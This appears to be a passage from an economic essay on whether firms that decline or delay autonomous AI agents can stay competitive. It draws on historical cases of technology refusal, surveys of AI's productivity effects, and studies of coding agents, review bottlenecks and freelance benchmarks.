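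Early adopters of electric motors gained less than one might expect. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with electric motors and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to this change.

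He also explained that waiting was sensible because an owner with a working steam factory had already paid for it. The following invented figures illustrate this.

| Yearly cost per unit of output | Running cost | Cost of a new building and equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing steam factory | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| New steam factory | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| New electric factory | 80 | 30 | 110 |

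Anyone building a new factory should choose electricity. But replacing the old steam factory would raise its owner's costs from 100 to 110, and new competitors need a price of at least 110 to break even, so the steam factory stays profitable until it wears out. Industries that were growing quickly electrified first because they were building new factories anyway. David's figures cover whole industries, so they do not show how many individual owners waited too long and closed.

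Swiss watchmakers had less time to adapt. The Japanese company Seiko put the first quartz wristwatch on sale in December 1969. Swiss engineers had already made quartz prototypes, but the industry consisted of hundreds of small firms that specialised in mechanical watches, and most were slow to change. Employment fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s, and the number of firms fell from about 1,600 to 600.

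Pierre-Yves Donzé argues in *History of the Swiss Watch Industry* (2011) that severe fragmentation and a strong franc, which made exports expensive, contributed to the industry's decline alongside quartz. Part of the industry recovered by adopting quartz, most famously in the cheap Swatch of 1983. Another part recovered by selling mechanical watches as luxuries, and these now earn most of Switzerland's watch export revenue. Buyers pay a very large premium for this obsolete technology, but they began doing so only after most of the industry's jobs had gone.

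### Nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials

Whole societies have also held back from technologies that promised large benefits. The research group AI Impacts studies such cases to predict how people might respond to dangerous AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because it might harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has investigated three of these cases.

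Several countries have blocked or restricted nuclear power, largely because of public fear after accidents such as Chernobyl. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such a country sometimes loses tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Italy banned nuclear power, while in the United States safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. France kept building reactors, and Italy, despite its ban, has long imported electricity, some of it from French nuclear plants.

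Restrictions also kept nuclear power expensive. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity lowered the cost of new plants by the same fraction. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants and small experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power is still uncompetitive in many places, so countries that refuse it today may lose less than they would have if everyone had kept building. Refusers can keep a technology uncompetitive in this way only if they make up a large part of the market.

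Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has deployed it, and climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments, partly on the ground that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though showing this would require experiments. Countries have lost little so far by holding back, because most of the benefit would come later, when warming is worse. The taboo on the subject may be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

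In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Ethics boards have little reason to approve challenge trials, since people blame them if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine comes late. A company that ignored the boards would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. All the vaccine makers faced the same norm against challenge trials, so none lost sales to a rival that broke it.

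The estimates of what people gave up are rough. For nuclear power, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, gives a range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which is lower than the tens of billions above. It also raises the more basic problem that it is unclear who was tempted. If nuclear power saves lives by reducing air pollution, the public benefits, but a power company earns nothing extra. Pfizer might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier. These cases therefore show that norms and regulators can stop something worth billions to society, but they don't show that a company will give up billions of its own.

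### What protected the survivors

| Refuser or late adopter | Main protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | Isolation, peace and control over rival lords | Fell behind safely until 1853, then rearmed |
| Mamluk cavalry | None | Conquest in 1517 |
| Austrian army | None | Defeat in 1866, then rapid adoption |
| United States, biological weapons | Doubtful value and a nuclear deterrent | No known military loss |
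| Amish businesses | Community labour, loyal customers and shared rules | Few failures |
| Amish farms | Little, as mechanised farms set the prices | More than half of households earn their main income elsewhere |
| Owners of steam factories | Equipment that was already paid for | Decades in which to switch |
| Swiss watchmakers | A luxury market, but only later | Loss of about two-thirds of jobs |
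| Vaccine makers | A norm that bound all of them | Slower vaccines, but no advantage for a rival |

In these cases, the outcome seems to have depended more on what the refuser's rivals could do than on why it refused. The samurai and the Mamluks had similar objections to guns, but the Mamluks lost their sultanate because they had the Ottomans as neighbours. Isolation protects a refuser well, but it can end suddenly. By the time Perry arrived, Japan was two centuries behind and had to catch up under threat.

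A separate market lasts longer if customers value the refusal itself, as buyers of mechanical watches do, or if they live by the same rules. Mutual restraint among competitors protects even companies that sell identical products. The Amish enforce restraint by threatening to expel members, and airlines are all bound by the rule that requires two pilots. Restraint is weaker without enforcement. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

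Doubtful value may be the most common protection for those who refuse a technology, and the easiest to overlook. If the technology does not work well, an organisation that declines it loses nothing, and its caution looks wiser than it was. *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644* (Noordam, 2026) describes a less clear case. Some Chinese officials still defended the older handgun and went on developing it after the war in Korea had shown the value of the newer harquebus. Experienced people can disagree for a long time about whether a new tool is better, and during that time a cautious organisation is not alone in holding back.

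### The missing cases

These cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching related writing, and then chose promising ones. Historians and journalists also prefer surprising stories, and an Amish workshop that prospers without computers is more surprising than a weaving shop that refused power looms and closed. The closed shop probably also left few records.

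Estimates of how many refusers survived can be far too high if failed firms leave fewer records. Suppose 100 firms refuse a technology and 20 survive. If records remain of all 20 survivors but only 8 of the other 80, a historian will find 28 refusers and conclude that 71% survived, when the true figure is 20%.

Matthijs Maas discusses the opposite bias in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget those that states considered and dropped, so they may underestimate how often restraint happens. For instance, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. Yet Maas's own examples include a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, a claim that Japanese historians reject.

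These cases show that refusers sometimes survive and suggest what helped them, but we can't calculate a survival rate from them. We also can't separate a technology's effect from other differences between winners and losers, such as the quality of Austria's generals or the value of the Swiss franc.

### How AI agents differ

Agents are much cheaper to adopt than most of these technologies. A factory owner needed new machines and perhaps a new building to benefit fully from electric motors, while a firm can start using an agent by paying for a subscription. If the new method in the invented factory example needed an investment of only 5 per unit instead of 30, its total cost would be 85, and competition could push the price well below the old factory's running cost of 100. The old factory would then lose money immediately instead of staying profitable until it wore out. Equipment it has already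 paid for would therefore protect a cautious firm much less.

Agents also improve much faster than motors or rifles did. American factories took about twenty years to go from 5% to 50% electric power. If agents spread five times as fast, firms would have four years to make the same decision, and the product would change several times in that period. Firms that decline could fall behind sooner. But rapid improvement also makes waiting more valuable, because the version a firm declines today may soon be obsolete.

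The Amish solution of working around a forbidden tool, or hiring someone else to use it, will probably be harder with agents. A firm that outsources its accounts to a company that uses agents still bears the risk of agent errors and has less control over it. Agents can also be useful in almost any office task, whereas tractors are useful mainly on farms. Kraybill and colleagues found that some suppliers accepted only online orders, which was a problem for Amish owners who were not allowed to use the internet. If suppliers one day deal only with customers' agents, firms without agents will have the same problem.

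Mutual restraint is also harder with AI. AI Impacts points out that people notice early when someone starts to build a nuclear power plant, but may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Outsiders would probably find it even harder to see whether a clerk or an agent approved a payment. Negotiations on autonomous weapons face the same difficulty. Maas adds that states found it easier to abandon technologies that took many years to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, and AI already has many. AI Impacts also expects companies to keep more of the value that AI creates than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering, so the temptation should be stronger.

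Refusal is easier to reverse when a technology costs little to adopt. Japan had to rebuild an arms industry after 1853, and Amish families who sold their farms could not easily buy them back. An organisation that adopts agents late can simply buy them, so its main handicap would be inexperience. That could still matter, since factories took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors.

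## How far ahead are firms that use AI?

How long a cautious firm can stay competitive depends largely on the adoption gap, the difference in performance between organisations that use a technology and comparable ones that do not. Economists have begun to measure this gap for AI, and most estimates so far are small. One study of European firms finds that AI raises labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4%. Executives in four countries estimate an average gain of 0.29%.

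These studies cover AI of all kinds, and most would count a firm as a user even if its staff only used a chatbot to draft letters. They therefore measure roughly what a firm loses by refusing AI altogether. A firm that uses supervised AI but declines autonomous agents counts as an adopter in these figures.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment.

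The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4%, or less than half a percent a year, and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%. The effect so far is probably small partly because executives used AI for an average of only about 1.5 hours a week.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to estimate the productivity gain. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.5%, productivity rose by 1.5%. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026.

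These averages are less precise than they look. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. An average of 0.6% could therefore mean that one executive in five chose that range and the rest reported no change.

When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, executives reported larger gains than their revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think this is probably because staff may work faster for some time before the firm sells more. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so optimism about AI could produce the same pattern.

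Both surveys mostly avoid selection effects, because each executive estimates what AI changed at one firm and nobody compares that firm with another. But executives have to guess what would have happened without AI. A finance chief whose company's sales rose by 3% can't easily tell how much of the increase came from a chatbot and how much from a new product or a competitor's mistake.

### Better firms adopt first

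Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't avoids the guesswork, but the result is again subject to the selection effect. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, so adopters would probably be ahead even if AI had no effect.

An invented example shows how much a simple comparison of adopters with other firms can overstate AI's effect. Suppose AI has no effect on output, and 50 well-run firms produce 110 units per worker while 50 ordinary firms of the same size produce 100. If 30 of the well-run firms and 10 of the ordinary ones adopt AI, adopters average 107.5 units and the others 103.3. Adopters are 4% ahead only because more of the well-run firms adopted AI.

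Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to remove this error from their estimate for the European Union, which is also 4%. They linked a survey of about 12,000 EU and 800 American non-financial firms to the firms' accounts. They matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar investment, innovation, management practices and outside finance. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as a stand-in for the EU firm's own decision. A talented manager may lead an EU firm to adopt AI early, but has no influence over how many similar American firms do so.

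This is better than a simple comparison, but it may not remove the whole selection effect. The researchers match firms partly on investment and management, so a well-run EU firm is matched with well-run American firms, which probably adopt more AI. Good management also raises productivity directly. The researchers control for country, sector, year and several financial measures, but if these controls miss some of the difference in management, part of the 4% is due to management rather than AI.

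The gains also varied widely by firm size, with medium and large firms gaining the most. Larger firms were more likely to use AI: 45% of firms with more than 250 employees did, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. A small accounting firm that refuses AI may therefore fall only a little behind other small firms, but further behind a large chain that competes for the same clients.

### Losses first, gains later

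In American manufacturing, productivity seems to have fallen when plants first adopted AI. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises above its starting point. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied it using US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. The AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar systems, since the surveys came before ChatGPT. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

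Their results also show a selection effect. Plants that used more AI appeared to produce more, but this advantage gradually disappeared as the researchers compared increasingly similar plants.

| What the comparison holds constant | Result for plants that use more AI |
|---|---|
| Other data tools and computer equipment | Higher output |
| Also size, industry and energy use | No clear difference |
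| Also management practices, age and workforce | Slightly lower output, but not statistically significant |
| Also buildings and machinery | 1.33% lower productivity |

The last figure is for plants whose AI use differs by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation. It refers to total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, McElheran and colleagues then compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI skills as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They estimated that using AI lowered productivity by about 44%. This estimate applies mainly to the roughly 3% of plants that used AI heavily only because they happened to have the skills, and these plants tended to have fewer digital records for AI to learn from. The method also magnifies any other difference between the two groups,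 because having the skills raised AI use by only about 8%. The researchers do not treat 44% as typical, and the loss of about 2% they found by following some 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 is easier to believe.

The losses have plausible causes. A system that learns to run a production line has to try new settings, and some of them waste material. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, partly because they dropped useful routines such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. This could explain about half of their productivity loss.

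Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and labour productivity. The data don't show when the gains outweighed the early losses. They also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they overstate the growth a firm could expect when it adopted AI.

A J-curve gives a cautious firm a temporary advantage, because its rivals' performance dips while they reorganise. But if the later gains are real, the cautious firm either falls behind or goes through the same dip later. Old firms with good routines seem to have the most to lose by rushing, and their most dangerous rivals may be young firms that have no routines to give up.

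Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found a similar curve in the profits of large American companies. They had a language model read the AI passages in 510 companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025 and score each company's use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (deep integration). In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022, and two-thirds of the high scorers were technology companies.

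To reduce selection effects, Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years. Outside the technology sector, companies' profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when they scored 3 than when they scored 1, and 12.6 points higher when they scored 5. When the researchers also controlled for trends within each sector, the drop at a score of 3 was no longer statistically significant, but the gain at a score of 5 was 15 points.

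Any competitor would find it very hard to survive against a rival with a gain of that size, but there are good reasons not to attribute the gain to AI. Yu and colleagues call their results correlations and note that successful companies can more easily afford AI. They also found only 19 cases of deep integration outside the technology sector, so one or two companies can change a result. For example, deep integration seemed to lower companies' market value relative to their assets by 23%, but the estimate fell to about 13% without Align Technology and Paycom, whose shares had dropped for other reasons.

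Another problem is that the scoring system partly selects for success. To score 5, a company's report has to present AI as central to its "strategy and financial performance", and a company whose AI project failed is unlikely to write that. Companies with deep integration also had no higher revenue per employee, which is hard to reconcile with AI doing much of their employees' work.

### What a 4% gap means for costs

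To see what the European estimate would mean for competition, suppose labour makes up 60% of a firm's costs. If each worker produces 4% more, the firm needs about 3.8% less labour for the same output (1 − 1/1.04). That saves about 2.3% of its total costs, before it pays for the AI.

A firm with a 5% profit margin has costs of 95% of revenue, so the saving is worth about 2.2% of revenue. This is *g* in the accounting test for a firm that refuses all AI. If its rivals passed the whole saving on to customers, and the firm gained nothing from its caution, it would survive, but its margin would fall from 5% to 2.8%.

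AI subscriptions reduce this saving only slightly. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, a saving of 3.8% is worth about $3,000, more than eight times the small firm's bill. This comparison leaves out the time staff spend learning to use the tools and reorganising their work.

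Higher wages and new equipment could reduce the saving much more. Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI paid higher wages. If wages rise by 1%, the saving falls from 2.3% to 1.7% of total costs, and if they rise by 4% it disappears. The researchers also attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, which means that each worker has more equipment and software to work with. A standard formula separates this from other gains:

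growth in output per worker = *α* × growth in capital per worker + growth in efficiency

Suppose that capital's share of costs, *α*, is 0.4 and efficiency does not change. Raising output per worker by 4% then takes about 10% more capital per worker, or 6% more capital per unit of output. This adds 2.4% to total costs, which cancels the labour saving, so the firm could not afford to charge less.

The true saving is probably between zero and 2.3%. Aldasoro and colleagues cite the fact that employment did not fall as evidence of capital deepening, but that would also be true if workers became more efficient and the firm sold more. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the gains in their survey, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions. But they don't subtract those subscriptions from revenue, so their efficiency figure is somewhat too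 high. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that firms gained more from AI if they invested in software, data and training, which also cost money.

A firm that refuses AI could lose customers even if its rivals never cut their prices, and lower prices may not be the main threat it faces. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, productivity gains were larger at firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers, while firms that used it to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. Some of the gains could be sales taken from competitors. If two equal firms each have sales of 100, and one adopts AI and takes 2 from the other, its sales per worker are then 4% higher (102 against 98), although the two firms' combined sales have not changed.

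### Does the gap keep growing?

A gap that stays at 4% is a very different problem from one that grows by 4% every year. The table shows how far adopters lead in labour productivity and how much they save in total costs, again assuming that labour is 60% of costs and excluding the cost of the AI.

| Years since adoption | One-off lead | Cost saving | Growing lead | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
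| 1 | 4% | 2.3% | 4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 2.3% | 12% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 4% | 2.3% | 22% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.3% | 48% | 19.5% |

A cautious firm with a 5% margin can carry on indefinitely with lower profits if the gap is a one-off. If the gap grows and rivals pass their savings on to customers, the firm is losing money by the third year. After ten years it would need a very large advantage of some other kind to stay in business.

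The European estimate can't show which of these will happen, because it is a short-run average. Aldasoro and colleagues write that AI raises the level of productivity and that its longer-term effects remain uncertain. Early adopters in American manufacturing grew faster, which is consistent with a growing gap, but also with firms recovering from an early dip and then levelling off. If a lead rises from 1% to 2% to 3% over three years, nobody can tell from those figures whether it will stop at 4% or reach 48%.

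The surveys make it unlikely that a typical adopter was gaining 4% a year before 2026. Three years at that rate would total about 12%, and executives would be very unlikely to have estimated that as 0.29%. A few firms could still have been gaining much faster than the rest, since averages hide them.

The gap could start to grow if each new generation of AI brings another one-off gain. A cautious firm would then fall further behind with every release until it bought the latest version and reorganised its work around it.

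Gains may also shrink as AI spreads to firms and tasks that suit it less well. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, developed a method to test this with Canadian business records. It measures each firm's exposure to AI as the share of its payroll that, before ChatGPT appeared, went to work generative AI could do. Because this measure dates from before firms could choose to use ChatGPT, it is less open to selection effects than actual use. Researchers can also use it to test whether each increase in exposure brings a smaller gain, and whether gains level off over time.

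Agyekum has so far tried the method only on 20,000 simulated firms, with diminishing gains built into the data. The main test detected the diminishing gains in 93% of simulations. This shows the method can work, but it does not estimate the gains for real Canadian firms.

If later adopters gain less than early ones, average results from early adopters will overstate what the remaining firms lose by waiting. But firms that decline agents only for safety reasons probably do work that suits AI well, so their losses may be closer to early adopters' gains than to what the average firm would gain.

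### Evidence from before today's agents

All of these data are old compared with the agents that firms can buy in December 2026. The manufacturing surveys predate generative AI, and the European study counts big data analytics as AI. The annual reports that Yu and colleagues used end with 2025. Even the newest answers in the four-country survey date from January 2026, seven months before Claude Code stopped asking for approval of each action by default on several plans. Most firms in these studies that had agents were probably still supervising them.

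The studies also define AI use differently. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in some business function. Counting users as non-users can make the gap look too small. If AI gives users a 4% lead, but a fifth of the firms counted as non-users also use it, the measured lead is about 3.2%.

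Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it for. Studies that omit this are even less likely to record whether the AI acts alone or a person approves each action, such as a payment. A large gap between AI users and other firms could therefore come entirely from supervised AI, and a firm would then lose nothing by declining agents. The average gap could also be small even if a few firms have gained a great deal from agents.

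## How much does autonomy add to AI that people supervise?

An organisation that distrusts autonomous agents can still use supervised AI, so it gives up only what autonomy adds. The studies of whole firms can't isolate autonomy's effect, because they count all kinds of AI together. Software development offers better evidence, because programmers and agents both leave detailed records. Programmers save their work in small steps called commits. They propose larger changes as pull requests, which someone usually reviews before they enter the product.

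Even in software, researchers measure very different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical study used five. The review concluded that assistants can raise productivity, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting.

### Open-source projects that already used AI

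*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) provides the closest comparison to the choice a cautious firm faces. The researchers studied projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that started to receive pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly between April and July 2025. Of these projects, 401 showed no trace of earlier AI tools, and another 117 had already used AI-assisted editors, which suggest code while a person writes. The researchers compared both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

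| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tools | Already used AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from a fault-scanning program | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

On average, projects that already used supervised AI gained almost no speed from agents. Their commits rose by 16% to 28% in the first three months after adoption, then fell to about 35% below the expected level by the sixth. Their code also became harder for people to follow, which tends to slow later changes.

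The estimate is imprecise because this group has only 117 projects. The margin of error on commits runs from roughly −14% to +23%, so a useful gain is still possible. These projects were more popular and more active than the others, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that reviewing and sorting the agents' work slowed the projects down. The agents date from 2025 and were much weaker than those on sale now.

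Some of the damage to quality may be avoidable. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the same projects and checked which ones kept written instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards and rules of conduct. Among projects with no earlier AI tools, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively, and commits by 38% and 28%.

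The study did not really test whether a firm should prepare before it adopts agents. It classified projects by the instruction files they had in November 2025, and fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions in this comparison had written any before the month they adopted agents. Teams that write instructions may also review more strictly or pay for better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

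Delegation also lets people do work they couldn't do before, which commit counts don't measure. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Suggestions help mostly in languages a developer can already read, whereas an agent can write, run and correct code in an unfamiliar one. Some developers probably installed the agent because they were about to start a project in a new language, so the agent didn't cause the whole increase. Developers who can't read a language will also find it hard to check the agent's work in it.

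### METR's trials

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on AI and programming speed in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. That result is now out of date, and it was never strong evidence about autonomy. As Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?*, the developers used AI interactively rather than leaving it to work alone.

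A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, although both margins of error include no effect. They think the true gains are probably larger, because many developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

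Because of this reluctance, a firm that refuses AI altogether may struggle to recruit programmers. This is less of a problem for a firm that refuses only autonomy.

In METR's latest trial, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. People directed the AI in both groups, so the result suggests that an organisation can gain a lot from better models while people stay in charge of the work, though one task can't establish a general rule.

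### More code, but not much more software

Agents speed up writing code far more than they speed up releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. For a developer who already used the first two, autonomy therefore added about 17% more commits (280 for every 240).

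But the total gain of 180% shrank to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. If autonomy's share of the gain stayed the same, autonomy added only about 5% to releases.

Company data look similar. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026. Firms that adopted coding assistants produced 5% more pull requests, which was not a statistically significant increase, while firms that adopted agents produced 23% more. Neither group completed significantly more tasks or projects. For agents, the researchers could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

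Quality seems to fall too. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, an analytics company, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

In nearly all of this research, someone still checked the agent's work before it went live. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, found that one person usually reviewed or corrected each agent's contribution. The studies therefore measure what happens when people stop approving each step but still approve the result. They provide little evidence of what a firm would gain by also dropping that final check.

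### The review bottleneck

If people must approve everything, the time they have for reviewing limits how much they can produce. Take a developer with 40 hours a week. For each task, someone has to produce the code or instruct the AI (*s* hours) and then review the result (*r* hours). If the developer reviews a share *f* of the results, weekly output is

tasks per week = 40 / (*s* + *f* × *r*)

The hours below are invented.

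| Arrangement | *s* | *r* | *f* | Tasks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 100% | 8 |
| Supervised AI | 1.5 | 1 | 100% | 16 |
| Agent, every result reviewed | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 32 |
| Agent, every result reviewed, but review takes twice as long | 0.25 | 2 | 100% | 18 |
| Agent, one result in ten reviewed | 0.25 | 1 | 10% | 114 |
| Agent, nothing reviewed | 0.25 | – | 0% | 160 |

Supervised AI doubles output, and an agent doubles it again. A faster agent would add little more, because the developer could review only 40 results a week even if the agent needed no instructions. If the agent's code takes twice as long to review, the agent loses almost all of its advantage over supervised AI. This may have happened in the projects that already had AI editors.

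The largest increase in output comes from skipping reviews. Checking one result in ten raises output from 32 tasks a week to 114, but if 5% of results contain a serious error, about five of them go unchecked each week. A firm would also need a use for 114 finished tasks. If its customers, designers or lawyers can deal with only 20, a firm that reviews every result loses nothing.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks itself. An AI code reviewer, for instance, would help a firm willing to rely on it, but a firm that insists on human approval would still have the same 40 hours.

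### Running several agents at once

Having to approve every step limits people more than having to approve every result, especially if they run several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at least once. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

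The top 1% of users at OpenAI had about 71 hours of agent work running on an average day. If their agents asked for permission every ten minutes, they would face 426 requests, or one every 68 seconds of an eight-hour day. Nobody could give that many requests proper thought. The median employee had 2.5 hours of agent work, which would mean 15 requests, so even at OpenAI, step-by-step approval would be far less of a burden for most people.

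People are also delegating larger jobs. Among individual Codex users, the share who made at least one request that would take an expert more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An organisation that wants to approve each step would have to split such jobs up or have someone monitor the agent while it works.

None of this measures productivity. Johnston and colleagues mostly work for OpenAI, which sells Codex. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool and many co-workers to learn from. The paper compares the change to electrification, when factories gained most after reorganising their work around electric motors. If that comparison is right, most outside users have not yet reached the stage at which autonomy brings large gains, and the small gains in the 2025 studies are a poor guide to future ones.

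METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covers seven of its own technical staff, points the same way. A language model estimated how long their Claude Code tasks would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while everyone else mostly ran one.

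These figures are upper limits. People choose tasks that suit AI, including some they would not otherwise have done. A researcher who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even the value estimate may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

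### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests what agents can do alone in work beyond software. It gives them real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as product design, architecture and video animation. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

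In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The rise suggests that the benefit of autonomy could grow quickly.

But the index doesn't measure profit, because it leaves out the cost of running the agent and of finding and fixing the projects that went wrong. It also doesn't measure what the same model could do with a person's help. A designer might need only ten minutes to repair a project that the index counts as a failure.

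Suppose a design firm has 100 projects. A professional costs $150 per project, an agent costs $10, and checking the agent's work costs $30. If the work fails the check, a professional does the project from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Professionals only | Agent first, with every project checked | Agent alone | Poor work sent to clients by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $15,000 | $18,625 | $1,000 | 97.5 projects |
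| 21% | $15,000 | $15,850 | $1,000 | 79 projects |
| 41% | $15,000 | $12,850 | $1,000 | 59 projects |
| 99% | $15,000 | $4,150 | $1,000 | 1 project |

With these costs, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. At a 41% success rate, the firm saves 14%, provided that somebody checks the work. A rival that skipped the check would deliver poor work on 59 projects in 100 and couldn't keep its clients, so a cautious firm has little to fear from it at this success rate.

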